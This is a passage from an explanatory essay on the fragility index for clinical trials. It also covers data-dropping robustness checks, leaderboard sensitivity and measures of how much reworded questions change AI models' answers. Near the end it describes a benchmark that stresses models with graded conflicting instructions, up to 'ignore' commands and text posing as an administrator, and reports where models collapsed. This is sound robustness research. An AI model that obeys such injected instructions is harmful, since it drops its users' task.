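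In *Are orthopaedic randomized controlled trials as statistically fragile as portrayed?*, Oeding, Ayeni and colleagues (2024) complain that orthopaedic reviews call trials fragile whether the median index is one or seven. They suspect that without an official threshold, researchers can choose the more attention-grabbing conclusion. Two statisticians have proposed guidelines based on a large database of trials, but Oeding and colleagues say that nobody has validated the guidelines and few people cite them.

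Many reviewers use the number of patients lost to follow-up as a substitute cut-off for the index. Oeding and colleagues use an invented trial to show how this can mislead. Treatment succeeded for 40 of 50 patients in one group and 26 of 50 in the other, giving a p-value of 0.006 and an index of 4. Suppose four more patients, two from each group, had dropped out and the researchers then found them. Even if their outcomes are as unfavourable to the treatment as possible, including them raises the p-value only to 0.023. It takes eight such patients, twice the index, to remove significance. This is because the index counts changes to the outcomes of patients already in the table, whereas recovering a missing patient adds someone to it. The comparison works better when researchers have counted the missing patients as free of events, since correcting such a record does change an existing outcome.

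Murad and colleagues made the most careful attempt to find a cut-off. They collected 201 heart trials published between 2007 and 2021 in six leading journals, all with at least 500 patients and a significant main result. The median index was 13. They then asked which index best identified the trials that had measured the treatment's effect precisely. A trial counted as precise if it passed two tests:

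- It had enough patients for 80% power to detect a plausible reduction in risk, which they set at either 25% or 30%.
- Its confidence interval excluded reductions of less than 5%, which they considered trivial.

The best cut-off was 19 for the version with a 30% reduction and 22 for the version with a 25% reduction. The AUROC for separating precise trials from imprecise ones was 0.90.

That score is high, but it is for identifying precise trials, and Murad and colleagues didn't check whether the trials with high indices turned out to be right. They also defined precision using the number of patients, the risk in the control group and the confidence interval. A reader can find all of these in the trial report and apply the two tests for precision without the index. Murad and colleagues say that formal judgements should use the confidence interval and the sample size, and they offer the index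 as a teaching tool and a simple way to explain results.

Their paper also gives a small reason to doubt that the index is simple to interpret. In 46 of the 201 trials, the index was higher than the number of patients lost to follow-up. This is reassuring, but Murad and colleagues describe these trials as "even more fragile". If researchers who study the index can read the comparison backwards, busy doctors probably will too.

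A cut-off of about 20 would also be unusable in many fields. The median index was 1.5 in Schröder and colleagues' collection of trials on children, and the highest in Li and colleagues' 66 preterm trials was 22. Almost no trial in either field would meet this standard, and doctors would still have to decide how to treat the children.

Defenders can answer that the 0.05 significance threshold is arbitrary too, and that the index doesn't need a cut-off if people just report it. Murad and colleagues suggest telling readers, for example, that a result is significant but would not be if two patients had had different outcomes. That statement is clear and true, but it leaves readers to decide whether two is a worrying number, and in a small trial of a very effective treatment it may not be.

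### Keeping the 0.05 threshold

Some statisticians object to the fragility index because it measures a result's distance from the significance threshold. Simon Gates, whose letter appears in Andrew Gelman's *Fragility index is too fragile*, welcomed the attention to the problems of statistical significance, but he wanted researchers to abandon the threshold instead of finding new ways to support it. Gelman agreed, calling the index "a clever idea but built on a foundation of sand".

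If p-values just below and just above 0.05 are nearly equal, as Walsh and colleagues themselves pointed out, then crossing 0.05 isn't important, and counting the patients needed to cause it wrongly treats it as important. One reader of Gelman's post added that the index covers changes in only one direction. Five more failures might have removed significance, but five more successes would have made the effect look stronger.

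The defenders' best answer is that the index makes the threshold stricter in practice. Alexander and colleagues point out that the index is above zero exactly when the p-value is below 0.05. A doctor who also requires the index to be above some higher number is therefore applying a stricter test, which will produce fewer false positives (significant results for treatments that don't work). They think medicine needs a stricter test because later research overturns so many published conclusions.

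Baer and colleagues estimated how much difference this would make for a trial of 851 patients, the size of FAME. Their estimate can be illustrated with 1,000 hypothetical trials of that size testing useless treatments and 1,000 testing treatments that work as well as the planners assumed.

| Result | Useless treatments | Working treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Significant, index above 5 | 13 | 602 |
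| Significant, index of 5 or less | 38 | 203 |
| Not significant | 949 | 195 |

Requiring an index above 5 would remove about three quarters of the false positives, but also a quarter of the correct discoveries. If half of the treatments tested worked, 98% of the significant results with an index above 5 would be correct, compared with 84% of those with a lower index. A low index is therefore some evidence against a result, but readers would be wrong to take "fragile" to mean "probably wrong", since most of the fragile results in this example are correct.

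A lower p-value threshold can detect slightly more working treatments than a fragility index cutoff with the same false-positive rate. Baer and colleagues compared the two in a larger trial of 1,235 patients, with both set to allow about one false positive in 1,000. Requiring a fragility index above 15 detected 48% of working treatments, compared with 54% for the p-value threshold. They acknowledge that this is a reason to prefer the p-value.

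Palmer goes further and argues that the Neyman–Pearson lemma makes any second cut-off worse than the original one. This overstates the lemma, which identifies the test that detects the most real effects for a given rate of false positives but doesn't determine what that rate should be. Someone who thinks 5% is too high can choose a stricter test without contradicting the lemma. The lemma does give a reason to expect Baer and colleagues' finding that a test built on the index can be less efficient than an equally strict test built on the p-value.

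Baer and colleagues nevertheless propose using the index to plan trials. Researchers would choose a minimum index in advance and recruit enough patients for the median result to reach it if the treatment works. For FAME, Baer and colleagues chose a minimum of 15, which raised the number of patients from 851 to 1,235. Each extra point on the index required about 48 more patients. For a second heart trial, FAMOUS-NSTEMI, they chose 25 because its main outcome mattered less to patients, and the number rose from 322 to 611.

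Planning a trial around the fragility index helps researchers recruit enough patients to meet it. With only the original 852 patients in FAME, researchers would detect a working treatment just 17% of the time if they required an index above 15. But a conventional plan for FAME, with 80% power and a significance threshold of about 0.01, also comes to 1,235 patients, so researchers can get the same protection without the index. A doctor may find it more natural to choose 15 events than a threshold of 0.01, but Baer and colleagues chose 15 and 25 by clinical judgement and offer no general rule. They also advise against using the index as a yes-or-no test once the results are in.

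### Whether a low index predicts reversal

Keith O'Rourke, a statistician who commented on Gelman's post, thought no single study should settle whether a treatment works. He suggested describing the index as a rough way to predict what a later meta-analysis would find. This would give the index a practical purpose if it predicted later findings better than the p-value did.

No published study appears to have tested whether a small fragility index predicts that later trials will overturn a result. Li and colleagues write that a small index means a later trial may do so, but they didn't follow up any of their 66 trials. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* uses the index to compare large and small trials of Covid treatments, and assumes that higher values indicate stability without testing it.

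Murad and colleagues mention a trial with an index of 1 that suggested drugs called beta blockers reduced deaths after surgery. Other researchers later discredited the finding, but doctors had already adopted the treatment and probably harmed many patients. Like LIMIT-2, this is a single case picked after the result had failed. Murad and colleagues' own sample of 201 heart trials included 18 with an index of 1, and it would be more useful to know how many of those results held up.

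*Evidence reversals in primary care research*, by Ruchon, Grad and colleagues, is the closest thing to a proper test. It covered 408 general medical trials published between 2002 and 2005 that had passed a check for quality and relevance. Doctors and pharmacists compared each result with the advice in a medical reference work in 2019. Later evidence had reversed 35 of the results, or 9%. Neither the number of patients nor the graded quality of the evidence predicted which results would be reversed.

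Ruchon and colleagues did not calculate the fragility index, so their study can't settle the question. Their result for trial size is mild evidence against the index, because the index tends to be lower in small trials. It also differs from Ioannidis's finding that small early trials were more likely to fail. But 35 reversals are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Only 18 of them went from apparent benefit to no benefit, which is the kind of failure the ordinary index is supposed to predict, and the other 17 went the opposite way. Ruchon and colleagues also counted a result as not reversed if nobody had studied the question again, so some of the trials that seemed to hold up may never have been retested.

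## Worst-case and typical changes to the data

The ordinary fragility index does not account for how likely the changed outcomes are. Some statisticians accept that this is a flaw but would rather keep the count and choose the allowed changes more carefully. Alexander and colleagues point out that the index involves two choices, which patients' outcomes to change and what to change them to, and that the usual calculation takes the most damaging option for both.

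The most damaging change to the data is sometimes the right one to study. For example, a regulator who suspects that someone tampered with a few records needs to know how much harm changing a few records could do.

### The breakdown point

Statisticians studied worst-case changes to data long before 2014. The breakdown point of a statistic is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to corrupt to move the statistic arbitrarily far. Suppose five households earn 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand dollars, so the mean and the median are both 40 thousand. If a typing error turns the last income into 60 billion, the mean rises to about 12 billion and the median doesn't change. One bad value is enough to move the mean arbitrarily far, but moving this median that far takes three bad values out of five.

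Changes to the data can reverse a significance test's result, though they can't make it infinite. In 1977 Donald Ylvisaker studied the smallest share of observations that can always determine a test's result, whatever the values of the others. This share describes the test in general, but in 1996 Zhang defined a version for a particular data set. For a two-by-two table, Zhang's version equals the fragility index divided by the number of patients, so the simulated trial with an index of seven and 800 patients has a breakdown point of 0.9%.

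Alexander and colleagues think the breakdown point and the fragility index serve different purposes, even though the arithmetic is the same. Breakdown points are used to study protection against extreme outliers. People who report a low fragility index usually mean that the trial could plausibly have come out the other way, but a worst-case count doesn't establish that.

### Removing the most influential data

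Many studies measure incomes, prices or test scores, so they have no yes-or-no outcomes to reverse. In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) instead look for the smallest share of the data whose removal would change a study's conclusion. They do this because survey teams fail to find some people, others refuse to answer, and some answers get lost or garbled. Governments also apply the findings to populations that differ somewhat from the one studied.

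Trying every possible removal is hopeless. There are more than a billion ways to remove four points from a data set of 400, and at one second per analysis they would take over 33 years. Broderick and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Run the analysis on all the data.
2. For each data point, calculate how fast the result would change if that point counted slightly less. This rate is its influence score.
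3. Sort the points by influence score.
4. Starting with the most damaging point, add up the scores until the predicted result crosses the line, for instance from positive to negative.
5. Remove those points and run the analysis again.

In symbols, each data point $n$ has a weight $w_n$, which is 1 if the point is in and 0 if it is out. If $\hat\phi$ is the result with all the data and $\psi_n$ is the influence score of point $n$, then

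$$\phi(w) \approx \hat\phi + \sum_n (w_n - 1)\,\psi_n.$$

Removing a group of points therefore changes the result by roughly minus the sum of their scores. The fifth step, rerunning the analysis without those points, confirms whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the reversal is real even though an approximation picked the points, but an even smaller group might also have reversed the conclusion.

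One example is a trial of microcredit, or small loans to poor households, with about 16,500 households in Mexico. Access to loans appeared to lower household business profits by 4.55 dollars a fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence score of 4.95 dollars, and removing it changed the estimate to a gain of 0.40 dollars with a standard error of 3.19. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of 7.03 dollars with a standard error of 2.55.

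The original estimate was well within the noise, so the change of sign isn't alarming. The fall in the standard error implies that one household accounted for about 70% of the estimate's variance, so its profit or loss must have been extreme. The significant gain is more striking, but Broderick and colleagues prove that removing a fixed share of the data, however small, can overturn any nonsignificant result if the sample is large enough. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, while the damage from removing the worst 1% of the data hardly shrinks at all. This also makes the reverse fragility index less useful as a warning about large trials. Changing about ten outcomes among 58,050 patients would have made the ISIS-4 result significant, but such a tiny share is to be expected in a nonsignificant trial of that size.

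The second example started with strong results. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery among 90,000 people for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. A year later, researchers had survey answers from about 23,700 of those people. Insurance improved all seven measures of health, mostly with p-values well below 0.01. Three of the measures are shown here.

| Measure | Effect of insurance (standard error) | Removals to lose significance | Removals to change the sign |
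|---|---|---|---|
| Health better than "poor" | 0.099 (0.018) | 100 (0.43%) | 155 (0.66%) |
| Not depressed | 0.078 (0.025) | 42 (0.18%) | 123 (0.53%) |
| Days a month unimpaired by poor health | 1.317 (0.563) | 10 (0.05%) | 73 (0.33%) |

The effect in the first row is 5.5 times its standard error, which gives a p-value below one in ten million. Yet removing 219 people, still under 1% of the sample, would have produced a significant result in the opposite direction.

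Sample size explains how both can be true. Let $z$ be the estimate divided by its standard error, and $N$ the number of data points. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, the theory of Broderick and colleagues implies that removing the worst 1% can change the sign whenever

$$z \lesssim 0.0266\,\sqrt{N}.$$

With 1,000 data points, only estimates with a $z$ below 0.8 are vulnerable. The limit rises to about 4 with 23,000 data points and about 27 with a million. (The constant depends on how the scores are distributed and can be as high as 0.0995, which is how an estimate with a $z$ of 5.5 could be overturned in Oregon.) So a measure based on the share of the data makes large studies look fragile, while Walsh and colleagues' count of patients makes small trials look fragile, and neither measures how likely the conclusion is to be wrong.

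Broderick and colleagues find the same sensitivity in simulated data with no outliers and a correct model, so outliers aren't the only cause. In a study of cash payments to Mexican villages, the results for better-off households were much more sensitive than those for poor households, even though the original researchers had already trimmed the largest values for the better-off group. Other results they examined held after the removal of 5% or even 10% of the data.

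Broderick and colleagues recommend more caution in applying sensitive results to somewhat different populations, rather than discarding the results. This is reasonable, but the removal changes the population in an extreme way. In Oregon, it roughly means leaving out insured people who were healthy and uninsured people who weren't. Leaving out the people who show a real benefit can make it disappear whenever the benefit is small compared with the ordinary differences between people.

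### When the shortcut fails

The shortcut can also miss real fragility. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* on the simplest kind of regression, which fits a straight line to data, and found that it failed in several ways.

In one simulation, 1,000 points followed a downward slope of −1 and one outlier lay at a million on both axes. The outlier pulled the fitted line up to a slope of almost 1, and removing it would have restored the downward slope. But the influence score depends partly on how far a point lies from the fitted line, and the outlier had pulled the line so near that its score was close to zero. The shortcut therefore removed an ordinary point instead.

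A cluster of outliers causes a different problem, called masking. In a second simulation, ten distant points together changed the slope from −0.99 to 0.52. Removing any one of them barely moved the line, because the other nine kept it in nearly the same position. Adding up their separate effects therefore greatly underestimated their combined effect. The sum was also much too small when the ordinary points were bunched so closely that they hardly determined a slope without the outliers.

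Huang, Burt and colleagues also found these problems in real data. In a study of 65,539 cells from mouse brains, removing 172 cells reverses the association between the activity of two genes. The shortcut failed to reverse it even when allowed to remove up to 656 cells. In a sample of 340 house sales in Iowa, larger swimming pools go with higher prices, but they no longer do if three houses are removed. The shortcut also failed to find those three houses.

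A slower method passed every test. It removes the single most damaging point, refits the line, recalculates every remaining point's effect and repeats. Removing one member of a cluster makes the effect of the others easier to see. On 75,000 data points with 50 variables, the method took about 75 seconds, compared with 0.03 seconds for the original shortcut and nearly an hour for one of the specialised alternatives. Other researchers have constructed artificial data on which it fails, but Huang, Burt and colleagues couldn't find a realistic case where it does.

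These tests covered only linear models, but the researchers suspect similar failures with more complicated ones. The results also mean that a reversal is certain once a rerun confirms it, while a search that finds none may just have been too weak. The same is true of a search for rewordings that flip an AI model's answer.

### Two votes on a leaderboard

Some of the same researchers applied the method to rankings of AI models. Chatbot Arena is a website where a visitor types a request, sees replies from two models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score $\theta$ for each model, using a formula also common in sport:

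$$P(\text{model } i \text{ beats model } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\theta_j)}}.$$

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, calculated how much each vote affected the gap between the leading models. They removed the most influential votes and recalculated all the scores. In a set of 57,477 votes, removing two changed which model ranked first.

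The second-placed model lost both votes, to opponents ranked 43rd and 45th. Under this formula, a loss to a weak opponent lowers a model's score more than a loss to an equal. Another AI model examined the two votes and judged that they differed from what a typical user would prefer.

The same check on other contests gave these results:

| Contest | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|
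| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| Professional tennis (ATP) | 6 of 278 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Three other leaderboards, for images, web design and search, needed between 0.09% and 0.25%.

Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's ranking was so much harder to change because its 80 questions were carefully designed and its human voters were experts. The expert voters can't be the whole explanation, because the ranking was also fairly robust when an AI model did the judging. The gap between the top two models probably matters more. On Chatbot Arena, the top two were successive versions of OpenAI's GPT-4, so a near tie is unsurprising. MT-bench compared only six models, and its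 top two, GPT-4 and Claude-v1, came from different companies.

The study does show that first place can mean very little. These votes gave a company choosing between the top two models on Chatbot Arena almost no reason to prefer one. Publishing a margin of error helps but doesn't entirely solve the problem. Chatbot Arena also ranks models using confidence intervals, and Huang, Shen and colleagues still found leaderboards where a model lost its sole first place after they removed a few votes. They recommend asking voters how confident they are, filtering out requests that don't distinguish good models from bad ones, and checking the quality of votes.

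None of this shows whether a particular answer is reliable. A leaderboard position summarises thousands of votes, and removing a vote changes that summary without changing anything either model wrote. When a rewording flips an answer, the model's response has changed. A model could hold first place by two votes and still give the same correct answer to every rewording of a question, while a model with a large lead could often change its answers because of a typing error.

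### Removing training examples

In an earlier paper, *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) studied simple programs that learn from labelled examples to sort texts into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. They looked for the smallest set of examples whose removal before training would have changed how the program classified one new text.

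In one case, the program wrongly called a favourable film review negative because of a single example, a hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could use such findings to contest automated decisions. For instance, a student given a poor grade by an essay-marking program could argue that the examples behind the grade were mislabelled or irrelevant.

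They used influence scores, much as Broderick and colleagues had, and then checked each answer by retraining. The method found a set for almost 80% of the film reviews but only about 10% of the essays. With one version of the program that classified tweets, it found a set for 90% of the texts, but retraining confirmed the flip for only 68%. The average size of the sets ranged from 134 to 569 examples, depending on the task and the version of the program.

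The number of examples was correlated with the program's stated confidence, as one would expect, but some confident predictions depended on only a few examples. Yang and colleagues therefore call the count complementary to confidence. They didn't test whether predictions with low counts were wrong more often, which an overseer would need to know, and they say the implications of a small set are unclear. The method is also impractical for the people who oversee today's chatbots. It was built for small linear models, and most overseers can't see the training data, let alone retrain without part of it, so altering the question is much easier for them.

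### Allowing only likely changes

The other way to improve the count is to exclude unlikely changes. Drug A's trial, with one heart attack among 100 treated patients and nine among 100 on placebo, has a fragility index of 1. That index comes from changing one treated patient's outcome to a heart attack, which only 1% of treated patients had.

In *Fragility indices for only sufficiently likely modifications*, Baer, Gaudino and colleagues (2021) propose a family of indices that exclude such changes. The user picks a minimum probability, $q$, and the calculation may change a patient's outcome only to one that is at least that likely. In a two-by-two table, an outcome's probability is its rate in the patient's own group. If $q$ is 5%, an extra heart attack on drug A is too unlikely to count. A placebo patient who had a heart attack may still be changed to one who didn't, because 91% of the placebo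 group didn't. The first such change leaves the p-value at 0.03 and the second raises it to 0.06, so the index rises from 1 to 2.

Walsh and colleagues' procedure always adds events to the group with fewer of them. When the groups are equal in size and events are rare, it therefore relies on the least likely kind of change. Restricting the changes corrects this but raises drug A's index by only one patient.

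Other statisticians have proposed different restrictions:

- Lin and Chu (2022), in *Assessing and visualizing fragility of clinical results with binary outcomes in R*, let the user limit the direction of the changes. If a hospital is more likely to miss an event than to invent one, the calculation can be limited to adding events.
- Baer, Fremes and colleagues (2021), in *On clinical trial fragility due to patients lost to follow up*, keep every known outcome fixed and vary only the outcomes of patients who went missing. This addresses the problem for which the ordinary index is most useful, and does so directly.
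- *Hypothetical case replacement can be used to quantify the robustness* (2021) counts how many treated patients with good outcomes one would have to replace with untreated patients. Since 9% of the placebo patients in drug A's trial had heart attacks, it would take about 11 replacements to add one heart attack.

A weakness remains, because requiring each patient's change to be likely doesn't limit how improbable the whole set of changes can be. In the simulated trial, 20 of 400 treated patients and 15 of 400 control patients had an event, and the difference becomes significant only if seven of those 15 control patients are changed to having no event. More than 96% of control patients had no event, so each change easily passes any ordinary likelihood threshold and the index stays at −7. But if the true rate in the control group were 15 in 400, a repeat of the trial would produce eight or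 fewer events in that group less than 4% of the time.

### Counting typical patients

The seven patients are also unusual because they must come from the 15 control patients who had an event, or 1.9% of the 800 people in the trial. Alexander and colleagues object that a reader who hears "seven patients" may think they could be any seven people in the trial.

The stochastic fragility index is the smallest $k$ for which more than half of all possible groups of $k$ patients in the trial could reverse the verdict. A group can reverse the verdict if changing the outcomes of some or all of its members, and no one else's, would do so. The threshold, $r$, is one half by default, but the user can change it. At $r=0$ one such group is enough, and the result is the ordinary fragility index.

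They illustrate this with the American presidential election of 2000. Al Gore would have won if 538 more people in Florida had voted for him. Florida's registered nonvoters were only 1.8% of all registered voters in the country, so one would have to draw about 30,000 registered voters at random for the group to be more likely than not to contain 538 of them. Gore would still have needed only 538 more votes, but few of the people drawn could have cast them.

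Alexander and colleagues don't give a stochastic index for the simulated trial, but it follows from their definition. Changing control patients who had an event can make the result significant, and so can nine extra events among the treated patients, since a split of 29 to 15 has a p-value of 0.043. The 380 treated patients without an event and the 15 control patients with one make up almost half the trial. A random group of 18 will usually contain at least nine of these patients, and a group of 17 usually won't, so the stochastic index is −18.

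That is surprisingly close to −7, because the new index limits which patients can be chosen but still allows any change to their outcomes. Most groups of 18 can reverse the verdict only if about nine treated patients suffer an event that just 5% of treated patients actually had. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a combined index that uses both restrictions. If each change must have a probability of at least 50%, the extra events among treated patients are no longer allowed. The group must then contain seven of the 15 control patients, so a random group needs about 350 patients.

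| What the calculation counts in the simulated trial | Patients |
|---|---|
| Fewest patients whose outcomes would have to change | 7 |
| Size of group at which most random groups could reverse the verdict | 18 |
| The same, allowing only changes with a probability of at least 50% | about 350 |

The last number is easy to misread. It doesn't mean that 350 outcomes would have to change, because seven would still be enough.

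The gap can be even wider in real data. Alexander and colleagues studied 1,629 smokers, some of whom quit. More of the quitters died, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for how long people had smoked. If we allow only changes with a probability of at least 90%, changing 30 outcomes would make the difference significant. The combined index is 1,517, nearly everyone in the study, because only 33 people could have contributed to the reversal and a group must include almost all of them to produce it. A doctor given this number might conclude that the result was extremely secure. The combined index also loses much of the simplicity that was the original index's main advantage.

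The user also has to choose two thresholds, $r$ and $q$, and the choice of $r$ seems to matter less. With no limit on the changes, moving $r$ from 0.25 to 0.75 raised the index for the smoking result only from 166 to 249. Moving $q$ from zero to 0.9, with $r$ at one half, raised it from 209 to 1,517. Alexander and colleagues have applied the index to only two real examples, so nobody yet knows how it behaves across many trials or whether it predicts which results will hold up.

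One suggestion is that future measures might also choose the new outcomes at random, which would bring fragility measures closer to p-values. That would answer the objection about unlikely changes, but it would again raise the question of why anyone needs a second number in addition to the p-value.

The worst-case count is for someone who fears that a few particular records are wrong or that an opponent chose them, while the typical-case count shows whether ordinary variation could have changed the result. People who test AI answers face the same choice. If one rewording in a hundred flips an answer, a determined attacker may well find that rewording, but an ordinary user will probably never see the answer change.

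## The case for testing AI answers with altered questions

An overseer can test an AI model's answer by rewording the question, asking it again and checking whether the answer changes. Clinical trials are harder to test. Nobody can rerun one with a single patient's outcome changed, so the fragility index remains a thought experiment.

Altered questions are a useful test because a model that can solve a problem should solve it however someone phrases it. A child who can work out the cost of six apples at 40 cents each can still do it if the teacher mentions the price first. If a model gets the original question right but the reworded one wrong, its correct answer depended on something other than the question's meaning and was partly luck.

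*Mapping from Meaning* (Cox, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a kind of overfitting, in which a system learns the details of its training examples instead of the general rule. Language models learn by predicting the next token, so a model may link an answer to one particular wording of a question but not to the question's meaning. Repeating the question in the same words then shows how strongly the model links an answer to that wording, which can differ greatly from how well it can answer the question.

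In *SPUQ*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, "Will Jay-Z reach the age of 60 before Kendrick Lamar?" The correct answer is yes, because Jay-Z is older. GPT-3 answered no with a probability of 92%, so repeating the question would usually have produced the same mistake. When the question was paraphrased four ways, GPT-3 answered yes to two versions and no to the other two, each time with a probability of at least 83%. The conflicting answers showed that these high probabilities were a poor guide to whether GPT-3 was right.

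### A geometric version of the argument

An overseer who doesn't know the correct answer to a question still knows that it stays the same when the question is reworded. *Inv-Entropy* (Song, Ji and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an overseer can learn from that fact alone. If a model gives different answers to rewordings of the same question, at least one of those answers must be wrong.

Song and colleagues prove a formula for this. Let $\hat f$ be the model's map, and take small random steps of typical size $\sigma$ along the true contour through a point $x$. Then

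$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat f(x')\big] \approx \lVert\nabla \hat f(x)\rVert^2 \sin^2\theta,$$

where $x'$ is the point reached, $\nabla \hat f(x)$ is the slope of the model's map and $\theta$ is the angle between the true uphill direction and the model's. If the two directions agree, the variance is close to zero. The more they differ, the more the model's answers vary.

Under the formula, variation in a model's answers is a sign of error, but a lack of variation doesn't show that the answers are right. If the model's map were exactly ten metres too high everywhere, its contours would match the true ones and its answers would never vary along them, but every answer would be wrong. The formula also deals with points and heights, whereas real questions and answers are text, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is too simple to describe a language model realistically.

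### Three ways to measure fragility

The easiest measure is the flip rate over a fixed set of rewordings. *Fragile Reasoning* used one rewording for each of 677 school maths problems, and three small models went from right to wrong on 28.8% to 45.1% of them. These percentages are out of all the problems, including those the models got wrong to begin with, so the share of correct answers that flipped must have been higher.

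Testing each question with one rewording gives a useful average flip rate for a model, but shows only whether each individual answer flipped. An overseer needs several rewordings of each question to rank individual answers. The result also depends on which rewordings are used. In *Fragile Reasoning*, changing the characters' names flipped 18% to 27% of the answers, while changing the format of numbers flipped 40% to 63%.

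Another measure is the size of the smallest alteration that flips the answer. It comes from research on image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. In 2013 researchers reported that they could make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Others then began to measure a classifier's robustness by the smallest change that would alter its label:

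$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+\delta)\neq f(x).$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $f(x)$ is its label and $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is the size of the change. This is the measure most similar to the fragility index, since both measure the smallest change that reverses a verdict.

Looking for the smallest change works well for pictures because pixels are numbers, so the size of a change is easy to define. Text has no such natural measure. Golsefid uses the share of characters that changed, calculated as $1-2M/T$, where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $T$ is the combined length of the two texts. Adding "not" and a space to a 100-character question gives a change of 0.02 but may reverse the meaning, while adding 100 characters of irrelevant text gives 0.33 and leaves the correct answer the same. Someone therefore has to exclude the edits that change the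 meaning before looking for the smallest remaining one.

The remaining option is to make an alteration stronger in steps and record the step at which the answer first flips. Golsefid used five levels for each kind of alteration, producing 4,473 test questions from 100 maths problems. For conflicting instructions, level 1 is a mild suggestion containing a word such as "perhaps", level 3 is an instruction to ignore something, and level 5 is worded as if it came from an administrator. Golsefid found each model's "collapse point", the lowest level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the original problems.

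None of the four models collapsed under paraphrasing, even at level 5, but all of them collapsed under conflicting instructions: GPT-4o mini at level 2, Phi-4 mini at level 4, and o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at level 5. These collapse points describe models, so an overseer would have to adapt the method to single answers. That is straightforward, but an answer that flips at level 2 might flip back at level 3. Levels also aren't comparable across types of alteration, such as typing errors and padding.

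The three measures can rank the same answers differently. Suppose one answer flips when someone doubles a space but stays the same under nine other rewordings, while a second stays the same under every small edit but flips under four of ten heavy paraphrases. The second answer looks worse by flip rate, 40% against 10%, but the first looks worse by both the smallest alteration and the graded series.

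The smallest alteration that changes an answer measures fragility in the worst case, while the flip rate measures it in ordinary use, provided the rewordings resemble what people really type. The flip rate is also the easiest to calculate, and most attempts to turn fragility into an uncertainty score have started from some version of it.

### SPUQ

In SPUQ ("sampling with perturbation for uncertainty quantification"), Gao and colleagues alter the input by asking ChatGPT to paraphrase it, adding meaningless extras such as blank lines or question marks, or replacing the system message, the general instruction that comes before a conversation. They can also change the temperature. The model then answers the original question and each altered version once.

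The main way to combine the answers is to measure how well the altered versions agree with the original:

$$c=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, s(y_0,y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

Here $y_0$ is the original answer, $y_i$ is the answer to altered version $i$, and $s$ measures how similar two answers are. The weight $w_i$ is larger for versions closer to the original question, which limits the effect of a bad paraphrase. If the weights are equal and the answers are yes or no, $c$ is one minus the flip rate. In the Jay-Z example, the answers to two of the four paraphrases matched the original answer, so $c$ is 0.5.

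Gao and colleagues also offer a second formula, which averages the model's confidence in its answers to the different versions of the question. They found that neither formula was always better. But the average ignores whether the answers agree. In the Jay-Z example, it would be 92%, the same as the original overconfident figure.

Tests of SPUQ on five models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a model gives 90% confidence to a group of answers and 60% of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.3. SPUQ halved the calibration error on average. When ChatGPT summarised articles, for example, the error fell from 0.41 with ordinary repeated sampling to 0.21. Most of the benefit came from the first five altered versions of each question.

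A method can have a low calibration error without helping an overseer decide which answers to check. If a model is right 70% of the time, a method that gives every answer a confidence of 70% has a calibration error of zero, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. SPUQ does better than such a method, because its confidence scores usually correlated more strongly with accuracy than those of the methods Gao and colleagues compared it with. However, part of SPUQ's improvement came from raising the temperature, which makes answers more varied and so lowers confidence across all answers. Cox and colleagues found that changing the temperature improved uncertainty scores but reduced accuracy, whereas paraphrasing improved the scores without reducing accuracy.

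### Spreading the same number of replies over more wordings

Cox and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that rewording itself helps. They compared asking one version of a question repeatedly with spreading the same total number of replies over several paraphrases, so extra replies cannot explain the benefit of paraphrasing.

To measure disagreement, they convert each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and add up the variances of those numbers. The total splits into two parts:

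$$U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{within wordings}} + U_{\text{between wordings}}.$$

The first part is how much replies to the same wording vary, on average, and the second is how much the average reply varies from one wording to another.

With six GPT-3.5 replies to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the AUROC for finding wrong answers was 0.790 when all six replies came from one wording of the question and 0.849 when each came from a different wording. Six wordings also did better than twelve replies to one wording, which scored 0.835. The next table shows results with twelve replies per question. The Natural Questions set contains questions people typed into Google.

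| Model and questions | One wording, twelve replies | Six wordings, two replies each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trivia | 0.835 | 0.864 |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 0.692 | 0.720 |
| Llama 2 Chat, trivia | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Llama 2 Chat, Natural Questions | 0.681 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 Base, trivia | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| Llama 2 Base, Natural Questions | 0.778 | 0.779 |

Paraphrasing helped Llama 2 Chat considerably but hardly helped Llama 2 Base, the same model before further training to hold conversations. Cox and colleagues suggest that this training made the chat model more sensitive to wording. If so, the method suits the systems people use, since nearly all of them have had such training, but one pair of models is weak evidence for a general rule.

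They also report that a larger share of the chat model's variance came from differences between wordings. This is weaker evidence than the AUROCs, because the formula for that share assigns 50% to any question on which every reply was identical, and chat training can make a model's replies less varied.

### Inv-Entropy

Song and colleagues turn the usual reasoning around. Instead of asking how much the answers vary for a given question, they ask how widely the questions vary for a given answer. Their method has five steps:

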